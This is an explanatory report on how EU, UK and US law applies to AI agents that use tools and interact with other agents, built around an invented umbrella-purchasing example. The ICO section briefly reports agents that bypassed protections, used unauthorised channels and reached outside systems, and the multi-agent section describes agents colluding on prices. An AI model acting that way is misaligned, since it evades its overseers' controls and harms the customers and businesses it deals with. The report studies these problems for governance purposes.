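# How law can oversee AI agents that use tools and work with other agents

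## What are tool-using and multi-agent systems, and why do they strain the law?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, with little human involvement. A chatbot stops after answering a question, but an agent built on the same language model can search a database, send an email or pay an invoice, then use the result to choose its next step. Two or more agents whose actions affect one another form a multi-agent system. They may belong to the same company or to different ones.

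Most AI law predates the wide use of agents. The European Union's AI Act, the most detailed of these laws, was proposed in April 2021 and entered into force in August 2024. It does not define an agent, as Nannini, Smith and colleagues note in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), but it covers agents because it defines an AI system broadly. Under the Act, an AI system is a machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. California and New York place their heavier duties on large developers, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt describe in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), while Singapore published a governance framework specifically for agents in 2026. The harder question is whether duties that suit one system, with one maker and one user, still work when the system acts through other companies' software and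 negotiates with other companies' agents.

### How an agent works

An invented case, the purchasing example, shows how the parts work together. A retailer restocks its shops using a purchasing agent, which a software firm built on a language model from an AI laboratory. The agent negotiates with a sales agent that a supplier runs, and it pays through a bank's payment tool. The retailer's manager instructs the purchasing agent to have 2,000 umbrellas in the warehouse by 1 September, at no more than €6 each.

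The model at the centre of the agent takes in text, produces text and cannot buy anything by itself. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes two layers of software around the model. The harness turns the model's output into actions and returns the results to the model as new input. The scaffold gives the model access to particular tools and modules, including a memory that keeps notes from one step, or one order, to the next. The software firm also writes standing instructions, such as which suppliers the agent may approach, and the manager adds the task.

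The harness then runs a loop: plan, act, observe the result, repeat. One run might go like this.

1. The model processes the instructions and the task and produces a plan: check stock, ask for a price, order, pay.
2. The harness sends a request to the retailer's stock database. Such a request, from an agent to outside software, is a tool call. The answer comes back that 400 umbrellas are already in the warehouse, so the retailer needs 1,600 more.
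3. The agent asks the supplier's sales agent for a price on 1,600. The reply is €6.40 each, which is over the limit, or €5.80 each for 2,000.
4. The model compares the offers with its instructions, and its next output accepts the 2,000.
5. The harness calls the bank's tool to pay €11,600. The tool holds the payment until a person confirms it. The manager, who expected a bill of up to €12,000, approves.
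6. The agent checks the receipt, saves a note that this supplier gives discounts on larger orders, and stops.

The retailer now has 400 umbrellas more than it wanted, although no part of the system malfunctioned.

That run shows all five features that Nannini and colleagues use to identify an agent. The agent breaks a goal into parts, calls outside tools, completes intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things outside itself and adjusts to results. They treat tool calls as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. How far the agent runs unattended is a design choice, since the harness can require approval for every action, some actions or none. Words such as "plan" and "negotiate" are shorthand throughout this field. Reid and colleagues use them for patterns of output that people would associate with planning or negotiating, without claiming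 that the agent understands or intends anything.

Real agents can go wrong in stranger ways than in the umbrella example. Gardhouse and colleagues open with an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock to what employees liked, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and ended the month with a loss. Anthropic tried again with improved models, better oversight tools and a second agent as "CEO", and results in its own offices improved substantially. But at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Both trials date from 2025, and agents have become more capable since. The difference in results between the two offices matters most for law.

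### Inside one company and between companies

A multi-agent system can stay inside one company. Coding assistants already start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. The agent that divides the job and assigns the parts is called the orchestrator. If the retailer ran separate agents for stock, purchasing and accounts, it could inspect all of them, change their instructions and switch them off. It has no such control over the supplier's sales agent. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren's policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, concentrates on interactions across company boundaries because no single actor sees the whole system in those cases.

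Reid and colleagues sort these settings into three grades by the minimum set of rules that binds every agent involved. In the first, one organisation governs all the agents. In the second, several organisations accept the rules of a shared platform or agreement. In the third, agents meet on the open internet under no common authority. The purchasing example falls in the second grade if the retailer and supplier trade on a marketplace with its own rules, and in the third if the purchasing agent finds the supplier through a web search. A deployer can fix less on its own as its agent moves from the first grade to the third.

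Agents and tools from different companies can work together because of protocols, which are shared technical rules for exchanging messages. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. The project compares it to a USB-C port, one standard plug for many devices. In the July 2026 version, a tool call is a few lines of text. A sample from the protocol's maintainers (2026) includes the operation ("tools/call"), the tool ("search"), the argument ("otters"), the protocol version and the calling program. A tool can also return a request for more input, such as a user's confirmation, and the agent's software then repeats the call with the answer attached. The bank's pause for the manager's approval could work this way. The maintainers count close to half a billion downloads a month of their main developer kits, a figure that measures developers'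 activity and only loosely reflects how much agents are used.

Agent2Agent, or A2A, connects agents to each other. Google launched it in April 2025 and soon gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open software projects. The first stable version followed in March 2026. An agent publishes an "agent card", a file that lists what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. Another agent's software reads the card and sends a task, which gets an identifier and moves through defined states such as working, input required, completed or failed. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, stresses that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque. This design choice has legal consequences. The caller sees the card, the task's identifier and state, and what the other agent sends back, but not that agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. In the purchasing example,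 the agent would reach the bank through the Model Context Protocol and the sales agent through Agent2Agent.

It is unclear how common such meetings are. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support the A2A standard and that it is in live use in supply chains and financial services. It also describes an extension by Google Cloud and PayPal that authorises payments when shopping agents deal with merchants' agents. But the foundation hosts and promotes the standard, and an organisation can support a standard without using it much. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups, and as of mid-2026 they found deliberate coordination between agents rare outside coding. They had yet to see an organisation deliberately connect agents across several business functions. They consulted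 only a selection of firms and the market is changing quickly, so both accounts may be right about different firms. Consumers' own agents have also begun to use services that companies built for people, so some meetings happen without anyone arranging them.

### Who is who in the purchasing example

The AI Act assigns duties by role, and Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reproduces the Act's definitions. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and developers can build it into many systems. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes.

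| Party | What it does | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Develops and supplies the language model | Model provider |
| Software firm | Builds the purchasing agent and sells it under its own name | System provider |
| Retailer | Uses the purchasing agent to buy stock | Deployer |
| Supplier | Uses a sales agent, which has its own model provider and system provider | Deployer of a different system |
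| Bank | Offers a payment tool that agents can call | None of the three, if the tool is ordinary software |

Nannini and colleagues point out that when an agent is built on another company's model, the law regulates the model and the agent separately. The laboratory is bound by the rules for general-purpose models, and the software firm and the retailer by those for AI systems, which vary in strictness with the agent's purpose. One company can hold several roles. For example, a retailer that commissioned its own purchasing agent and put it into service under its own name would be both system provider and deployer.

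### How groups of agents fail

Agents that work well alone can still fail when they interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts these failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a clear objective but cannot align their behaviour to reach it. Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on different driving rules. One learned the American practice of pulling to the right for an ambulance, the other an Indian convention of pulling to the left. Both aimed to clear a path, but they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The researchers chose conventions that clash, so the experiment shows that the failure is possible but doesn't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use. In the purchasing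 example, two copies of the agent at two branches might notice the same shortage in the shared warehouse and each order 1,600 umbrellas.

Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues define it broadly, as any outcome where at least one agent could be better off without another being worse off, which includes lawsuits and overfished lakes. Their everyday example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Purchasing agents could reserve suppliers' stock in the same way. They also cite a simulation of shared fisheries, pastures and pollution in which even the most advanced of 15 language models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Making agents more obedient to their owners would not solve this problem, since every agent in the restaurant example may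 be doing what its own user wants.

Collusion is cooperation that benefits the agents at someone else's expense. Petrol stations in Germany began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and Hammond and colleagues report that margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Those algorithms were simple compared with today's agents. In the purchasing example, the sales agents of rival suppliers might all learn that the suppliers earn the most when they all charge €7 for an umbrella.

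The law cannot address such failures by checking agents one at a time. Reid and colleagues argue that some failures cannot be reduced to the faults of individual agents, so governance should target the interacting system. Nugteren adds that tests of combined models have already found harm from pairs in which each model had been judged safe.

### Three kinds of law

Three kinds of law apply here, at different times. Product-safety law puts duties on those who supply a product, both before sale (assess the risks, document the design) and after it (monitor, report accidents, withdraw dangerous products). The AI Act is mostly law of this kind, and Gardhouse and colleagues trace its assessment procedure to existing EU product-safety legislation. Conduct law governs what businesses do, by whatever means, and includes competition, consumer-protection, data-protection and financial rules. Liability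 law determines who compensates whom after a loss. Suppose rival suppliers' sales agents do push the price of umbrellas up to €7. A product-safety authority would examine how the makers of those agents assessed them, and a competition authority would examine whether the suppliers coordinated. To get its money back, the retailer would have to sue under some other law, because the AI Act creates no private right to sue. In practice the three kinds overlap. Nannini and colleagues list the EU's data-protection regulation, its cybersecurity rules for digital products and its revised Product Liability Directive among the laws that a provider of agents may face at the same time as the AI Act.

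### Three assumptions and where they break

Gardhouse and colleagues find three assumptions behind the AI Act's design: a system has clear limits when it enters use, its risk stays fairly stable afterwards, and lawmakers can assign each duty to a clearly defined actor. Nannini and colleagues report much the same set from earlier legal scholarship. These assumptions are an interpretation of the Act's structure, since the Act states none of them, and parts of the text conflict with them. The Act's definition of an AI system allows for adaptiveness after release, and Article 72, as Nugteren notes, requires providers to analyse how their systems interact with others. Gardhouse and colleagues also concede that other complex technologies fit badly into rules for discrete products. The dispute is about how much worse agents fit, and the umbrella example gives some idea of the difference.

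The first difficulty is deciding where the system's bounds lie. The model, the harness, the instructions and the memory clearly belong to the purchasing agent. The stock database and the bank's tool determine much of what it can do, but the software firm controls neither. The sales agent influenced the outcome most, because its offer of two prices raised the order from 1,600 to 2,000. Agent2Agent hides the sales agent's model, memory and plan from the software firm, so the firm could not have examined the two agents together before release. The retailer may also deal with a different supplier next week. Nugteren quotes the Gradient Institute, where Reid and colleagues work: "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." In this case, a careful assessment of the purchasing agent alone might have found nothing to correct.

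The assumption that risk stays stable fails less noticeably. After the run, the agent's memory holds a note that larger orders bring discounts, so next month the agent may ask for larger quantities from the start, even though nobody has updated the software. Meanwhile the laboratory may replace the model, the bank may add credit to its payment tool, and the supplier may install a tougher negotiator. The vending machine's losses at the Wall Street Journal came solely from a change in its surroundings. The Act calls a change after release a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or intended purpose. Nugteren objects that this treats change as a discrete event, whereas an agent's memory grows note by note and no single note marks the moment to reassess. Nannini and colleagues argue that a high-risk agent, which is subject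 to the Act's full set of safety duties, cannot at present meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace.

Another question is who answers for the 400 surplus umbrellas. The laboratory trained a model that took the larger offer. The software firm built in a price limit but no quantity limit. The manager approved a sum without looking at the order, the bank's tool displayed only the sum, and the supplier had set its sales agent to push volume. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem, in which control and knowledge are spread so widely that no participant has a complete view of the risk. The Act divides duties among the model provider, system provider and deployer, and has information pass down the chain. But the laboratory cannot foresee every combination of tools that its customers will assemble, and the retailer may lack the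 technical access to notice or override what its agent does. The bank has none of the three roles, so contracts mostly govern what it must tell the others. Any duties the supplier has concern its own sales agent.

Conduct law and liability law depend less on the first two assumptions. A competition authority can investigate why umbrella prices rose without deciding where one agent ends and another begins, and a court hearing a contract claim need not decide whether the agent has changed since its release. Both must still find a person or company to hold responsible, and the number of parties involved makes that harder for them too.

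## Does ordinary law already cover what an agent does?

Ordinary law already largely covers what an agent does. Consumer, financial, data-protection and contract law governed businesses long before AI agents existed, and none of them has a general exemption for work that a business hands to software. An agent is not a legal person and cannot own money or be a party to a lawsuit, so when it misleads a customer or overpays a supplier, any legal action has to be against the person or company behind it. If existing law were enough, governments would need to enforce it better but write few new rules. UK regulators set out this position in late 2026 and soon had to apply it to a product launch.

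### Four UK regulators

Four existing regulators share most of the oversight of AI agents in the UK. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer law, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial firms. The Information Commission, which still uses the abbreviation ICO from its former name, enforces data-protection law, and Ofcom oversees communications and online safety. They coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF).

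*Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, a joint statement published by the UK regulators in the DRCF on 30 October 2026, explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act on behalf of consumers. KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026), citing a report in the trade magazine CIO, lists the laws as those on competition, consumer protection, data protection, online safety, financial services, payments and cyber security. According to the same account, the regulators wrote that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it".

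One agent can concern all four regulators at once. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary on an earlier DRCF paper, gives a retail assistant as an example. Ashurst, another law firm, imagines a payment agent that commits fraud with personal data on a streaming platform. Ashurst advises companies to assess all the relevant areas of law together while designing the agent.

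On 16 November the regulators followed the statement with a letter to the Chancellor, the culture and business secretaries and the Minister for AI. The DRCF (2026) describes it as an update on their joint work and what they expect of firms. According to KBY Technologies, which compiled the details from two published accounts, a firm must meet its legal obligations before launch, check whether it needs authorisation or registration, and put safeguards in place against fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations. Users must stay in control. The agent must not undermine the operational resilience of connected systems (their ability to keep running when something fails). Banks and telecoms companies that make deals with agent providers keep their own duties to customers who act through an agent.

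The regulators also expect firms to assess later changes to a product against the same requirements and to stay in contact with the regulators after launch. This partly addresses the problem of agents that change after release, although an expectation in a letter carries less weight than a statutory duty.

The letter also included a complaint that, although some firms had approached the regulators early, "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). A firm needs the FCA's authorisation before it offers regulated financial services, but no general rule obliges a company to show a new consumer agent to the CMA before selling it. For the most part, the regulators can only ask for early contact and warn that they will use their powers later.

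Companies have had clear notice that blaming the agent will not work as a defence. KBY Technologies goes further and reads the letter as moving liability to the deployer. That seems too strong, since regulators cannot shift liability by writing to ministers, and KBY itself notes that the letter contains no new rule.

### The launch of Muse

Meta launched Muse, its personal AI agent, in the UK on 24 November, eight days after the letter. In a statement the same day, the CMA (2026) said agents are subject to the same rules as any other product. A business must treat people fairly, act in good faith and give customers clear information that leaves out nothing important. The CMA considers these principles especially important for agents because suppliers will always know far more than customers about an agent's limits and risks.

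In practice, the CMA said, the agent must work the way the supplier presents it. Customers need to learn about its risks when they sign up, and again during use when they decide how much access or freedom to give it. They must be able to control it easily. The terms and conditions must match the marketing and contain no unexpected terms about who is responsible if something goes wrong. Suppose a supplier advertises that its agent always asks before spending money, but the small print allows purchases of up to £50 without asking. On the CMA's account, that mismatch would be a problem even if the agent never bought anything unwanted.

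Meta had told the CMA of its plans several weeks earlier, and after discussions it changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA did not say which terms changed, and it is still talking to Meta and reviewing how Muse works in practice. This is the best evidence so far that ordinary law can influence an agent before anyone complains of harm. But it is a single case, in which a large company approached the CMA about a product that was already attracting attention. A small developer could launch an agent without talking to the CMA.

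Businesses that use agents to serve customers also have duties. The CMA published guidance for them in March 2026, and Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* summarises two of its expectations. People should regularly review how an agent handles prices, marketing, refunds and complaints. If an agent's results break the law, the business must correct its workflow promptly, especially if the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable people.

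The CMA left some of the oversight to consumers. It advised them to check an agent's permissions when they sign up and regularly afterwards, and suggested that some might start by giving the agent little autonomy and add more as they learn how it behaves. It and the other regulators also opened an online form where people can describe their experience with Muse and other agents. These reports may reveal misleading terms or unwanted purchases, but they are less likely to reveal a problem between two companies' agents, because a customer who overpays after the agents interact sees only the price.

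### Payments and financial advice

The FCA published its page *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on the day Muse launched. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA's main concern is agents that go beyond informing people to move money, arrange loans or make investment decisions at speed.

Whether a company needs authorisation depends on what its agent does. Payment services, credit broking and financial advice may all require it, even if the company calls itself a technology provider. An agent can also become a regulated service later if its functions change. If the purchasing example took place in the UK, the software firm would have to determine whether its agent only passes the retailer's order to the bank or provides a payment service itself.

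Firms that the FCA regulates and their senior managers stay responsible even if the firm bought the AI system from someone else. They must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls would work in real time and under stress. The FCA also pointed to its Consumer Duty, which includes an obligation to avoid causing customers foreseeable harm.

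Banks have a further problem because the agent may belong to the customer. According to Albu, the FCA wants firms to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It asked them to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and what liabilities they would take on. In the purchasing example, the manager's confirmation covered only the sum, so it could catch a payment of €116,000 but miss an order for 400 too many umbrellas.

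### Personal data and the October enquiries

The ICO began asking AI companies about agents before Muse arrived. On 8 October 2026 it announced enquiries to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The enquiries concerned recent tests and deployments, according to Stan's *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (2026). In some reported cases, agents bypassed protections, used unauthorised channels and reached outside systems such as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) quotes Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation: "the fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance".

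These were enquiries, and the ICO did not announce that anyone had broken the law. It also opened a call for evidence, which ran until 20 November, on how organisations manage the data risks of agents. Poireault (2026) reports in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* that the replies will feed into guidance and a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The ICO was therefore insisting that the law applies while it was still collecting evidence on what compliance involves.

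In the same announcement, the ICO admitted that the law fits some AI practices poorly. DIGIT reports that current methods of training foundation models, the large models that agents and chatbots run on, make it technically hard to comply with data-protection law. The ICO is raising these "boundaries of the law" with the government. Its admission is about training, so it doesn't support a claim that what agents do afterwards falls outside the law. But a problem that began in training can still affect an agent that runs on the model, and a deployer that didn't train the model cannot fix it.

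JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* describes a January 2026 report in which the ICO says organisations stay responsible for the agents they use because they can decide which actions an agent may take and which information it can reach. The ICO presented the report as early thinking and told readers not to treat it as guidance. Its argument works well for a company's own agent, but less well once that agent has passed a customer's address to another company's agent, because the first company can restrict what it sends but cannot see what happens next. The second company has its own duties under data-protection law, but the customer may not know the company exists.

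### The American counterpart

US consumer law starts from a similar principle. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, whatever technology a business uses. When the Commission announced five cases against AI-related businesses in September 2024, its then chair, Lina Khan, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". Most of those cases were about what companies had claimed about their AI when selling it, so they offer little guidance on who is responsible when an agent does something its user never asked for.

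In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* still called responsibility for harm to consumers a wide-open question. This is compatible with Khan's remark, because the law can apply to every company involved and still leave it unclear which of them broke it.

### How an agent can bind its user

In the purchasing example, contract law determines whether the retailer must pay for the umbrellas. A contract normally requires two parties who intend to make one, but here two programs agreed on the deal and the manager approved only the payment.

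American law addressed contracts made by software long before language models. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, completed the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in 1999, and every state except New York has adopted it. The Act defines an electronic agent as a computer program, or other automated means, that a person uses to start an action or respond to electronic messages without a human reviewing each one. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The drafters explained in their official comment that the intention needed for a contract comes from programming and using the machine. They regarded the program as a tool, and a person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

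They were thinking mainly of programs that follow preset instructions. But in the comment they also anticipated software that learns from experience and acts autonomously, and they left it to the courts to adapt the definition. Without a statute, English judges reached much the same result for simple machines. In a 1971 case about a car park, Lord Denning treated an automatic ticket machine that was ready to take money as an offer from its owner.

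The rule for human agents better protects the person they represent. If an employee buys something without permission, the employer can often refuse the deal unless it had given the seller reason to think the employee was authorised. The seller may then be able to sue the employee. If the buyer was unauthorised software, the seller would have no employee to sue, which is a good reason to hold the user to the deal. Treating the software as a tool protects strangers who deal with AI agents and puts the risk of odd behaviour on the company that chose to use one.

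The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, drafted by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, takes a similar approach. It treats an automated system's action as the action of the person who uses the system to carry it out, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. The model law has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it.

A business can also refuse to deal with agents at all. KBY Technologies cites a report in The Register that Amazon has blocked shopping agents from its main site, Walmart admits them through its own gateway, and United Airlines bans transactions by unauthorised bots.

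### The umbrella deal under contract law

In the purchasing example, the retailer almost certainly has to pay, because the price was within the limit and the manager approved the €11,600. The retailer needed only 1,600 umbrellas, but contract law does not release a business from a contract just because it made a poor bargain. Buying 1,600 at the other price on offer, €6.40 each, would have cost €10,240, so the 400 surplus umbrellas added only €1,360 to the bill.

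Suppose instead that the agent had accepted €6.40 and the payment had gone through without a pause. The agent would have broken its instructions, but the retailer would probably still have to pay, since the supplier could not see a limit that existed only in the manager's message. If the agent had mentioned the limit while negotiating, the retailer could argue more strongly that the supplier knew, or should have known, that the agent had no permission to pay more. But because the messages were exchanged between two language models, it is not obvious that anyone at the supplier knew about the limit.

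The same difficulty arises with plain errors. Imagine the purchasing agent agrees to €58 an umbrella. Under English law and legal systems based on it, a buyer may escape a contract if the seller knew the buyer was mistaken about its terms. Singapore's Court of Appeal had to apply this doctrine to software in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on the exchange Quoine, a trading firm's program sold the cryptocurrency ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and the firm sued.

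The court ruled against Quoine. Both sides' programs did only what their code dictated, so the majority asked what the trading firm's programmer had known or believed when writing the software and up to the time of the trades. It found that the programmer had not known of any mistake. This test makes sense when one person writes the pricing rule, but it suits the sales agent badly because several companies shaped what the agent does. None of them chose the €58 price, and perhaps none of them could have predicted it.

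The UN model law has a different test. The supplier could not rely on the €58 price if the retailer could not reasonably have expected its agent to agree to it and the supplier knew or should have known this. A court could apply this test to language models without reconstructing a programmer's thoughts, but it would still have to decide what a supplier should notice when software negotiates on its behalf.

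False statements are easier to deal with. If the sales agent wrongly told the purchasing agent that another buyer was about to take the last umbrellas, the retailer could argue that the supplier had misled it into buying. A Canadian tribunal took this approach in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), after an airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay. The small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but it follows directly from treating the chatbot as part of the company's business.

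Most of the consumer protection described above does not help the retailer, because the retailer is a business. A UK shopper whose personal agent bought an umbrella online could usually cancel within 14 days. A shop whose agent ordered 2,000 umbrellas would have to rely on its contract with the supplier, or try to recover its loss from the software firm that built the agent.

### What happens between the companies

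Ordinary law therefore gives a usable answer to many disputes about one agent or one deal, but mostly after a loss or a complaint. Exceptions such as the FCA's authorisation requirement and the changes to Muse's terms still concern one company and its own product.

The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026) mentions that agents will interact with each other, but it is meant to inform debate and creates no duties. The closest the regulators have come to a rule about interaction is the expectation that agents should not undermine the resilience of the systems they connect to. That could cover an agent that floods a supplier's website with requests, but it would be harder to apply where every agent behaves reasonably and the problem is how many there are.

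Citizens using public services are also not the regulators' priority, as Loosemore, a former official in the UK government's digital service, points out. Loosemore knows of no published government position on agents that use those services for people. Benefits or medical appointments can matter more to a person than a purchase, and mistakes with them are corrected in different ways. Loosemore fears that the large technology companies will set the terms if ministers wait.

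Suppose 50 retailers use purchasing agents, which all receive a forecast of a wet September on the same morning. Each agent reserves umbrellas from several suppliers, planning to cancel what it doesn't need. The suppliers' sales agents detect the surge in demand and raise their prices, which leads the purchasing agents to reserve still more. By noon, small shops can't buy umbrellas at a reasonable price, although the warehouses are full. Every agent has followed its instructions, and the contracts are probably valid. A competition authority could investigate if it suspected coordination, but a shortage doesn't prove it. None of the rules described here would have required the companies to test how the agents behave together, or would require anyone to reconstruct what happened.

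## When does the EU AI Act treat an agent, or a group of agents, as high-risk?

The EU AI Act requires some companies to assess an AI system before anyone uses it, but most of its substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, and many agents are not high-risk. An agent's class depends mainly on its provider's intended use and very little on how much it does without supervision. The purchasing agent can commit the retailer to a €12,000 order without being classed as high-risk, while an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it never spends money.

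### No separate category for agents

The Act still does not define an agent. Conventus Law, a legal news service, reports that the European Commission considered adding agentic concepts when the EU amended the Act in 2026 but decided against it. Nannini and colleagues think the original Act left out a definition deliberately, because a definition based on what a system does doesn't have to be rewritten each time developers change how they build systems.

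According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of official answers for companies, the existing definitions of an AI system in Article 3(1) and a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) are enough to cover agents. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. The definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy", so it covers an agent that asks for approval before every action as well as one that never asks. Nannini and colleagues take the same definition's reference to adaptiveness to include memory, such as the purchasing agent's note about discounts.

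### Two routes to high-risk status

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is if it is a product that EU safety law already regulates, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent body's approval before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

Most agents that qualify as high-risk will do so by the second route, the list of uses in Annex III. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Within each area, only the specific uses listed count.

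Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documents. The provider classifies its own system before release. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act's rules on AI systems, can check that classification.

Suppose the software firm sells the retailer a second agent, for hiring warehouse staff. It uses the same model as the purchasing agent and similar tools, but it reads CVs, ranks applicants, books interviews and drafts rejections. Nannini and colleagues place such recruitment agents in Annex III, point 4(a), so the hiring agent is high-risk. It would still be high-risk if the manager read every CV and made every decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May,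 explain that human involvement does not change what a system is for.

Annex III lists no use that covers buying umbrellas. The purchasing agent could also check suppliers' finances without becoming high-risk, because Annex III covers the creditworthiness of natural persons and the draft excludes systems that assess only companies. If the agent also scored self-employed umbrella makers on their personal finances, it would probably be high-risk.

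The Act's high-risk rules protect health, safety and fundamental rights, which explains much of the difference in how it treats the hiring agent and the purchasing agent. A rejected applicant may never learn that software ranked them last, while the retailer chose its agent, can read the invoice and has a contract to rely on. The purchasing agent can do more financial damage in an afternoon than the hiring agent can, but this doesn't affect how the Act classifies it.

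A provider can sometimes exempt a system even though its use is on the list. Article 6(3) allows this for four limited jobs:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving work that a person has already finished
- detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions
- preparing for an assessment that comes later

The European Commission's example of a narrow procedural task is a system that sorts school applications by the grade applied for. A system that labels documents as more or less useful to the person deciding does more than that. The exemption also excludes systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating their personal characteristics. An agent that ranks applicants by how well they are likely to work is profiling them, so the hiring agent does not qualify for the exemption.

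### Agents sold for any purpose

Unlike the hiring agent, many agents on the market have no fixed job. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk because people could use them for anything.

Under the draft guidelines, whether an agent is high-risk depends on how the provider presents it. If the provider offers a system for a broad range of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses become part of the intended purpose and the system is high-risk. The European Commission applies this particularly to uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. For example, if the software firm sells an "office agent" whose terms prohibit recruitment, but a video on the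 firm's website shows it shortlisting candidates, the agent is high-risk. To avoid that, the firm would have to exclude recruitment clearly in its contracts, instructions and advertising.

The rule is strict, and a court might not accept all of it. The Act distinguishes intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, but the draft guidelines come close to treating a foreseeable use as intended whenever the provider is silent. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Without a rule like this, however, a provider could avoid the high-risk class by not saying what its agent is for.

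If a firm genuinely excludes recruitment from the intended uses of its office agent, a customer such as the retailer may change the agent's intended purpose by using it to shortlist applicants anyway. The customer can then take on a provider's duties under Article 25.

### Several agents as one system

A provider might also try to avoid the high-risk class by dividing the work among several agents. Under the draft, however, AI systems count as one system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The European Commission extends this to agents that coordinate through linked actions, provided that together they serve an intended high-risk purpose. For example, if one agent extracted facts from CVs, a second compared them with the job description and a third produced the shortlist, all three would be high-risk, even though the first looks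 like a narrow procedural task when assessed alone.

A fourth agent that only books rooms for the interviews might not be high-risk. The draft exempts procedural or preparatory functions that are genuinely separable and do not feed into the decision. Freshfields, another law firm, describes this as a limited carve-out. It may be narrower still, because a later paragraph of the draft denies the exemption to a system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating the separability test. Read literally, that paragraph would deny the exemption to the booking agent too. The final text should make clear which reading is right.

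The rule on linked agents works best when one company designs the whole arrangement. Suppose the hiring agent asks another firm's agent to check applicants' references. The two might well form a single high-risk system, but the draft's paragraphs on linked systems do not explain which firm would be its provider. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, which may answer this.

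The European Commission does not seem to have finalised its classification guidelines, as its page for them offers only the May draft. It extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission promised to adopt the final text by the end of the year. The rules on general-purpose and linked agents are therefore the Commission's provisional reading, and companies that classify their agents now may have to do it again.

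### What applies now and what comes later

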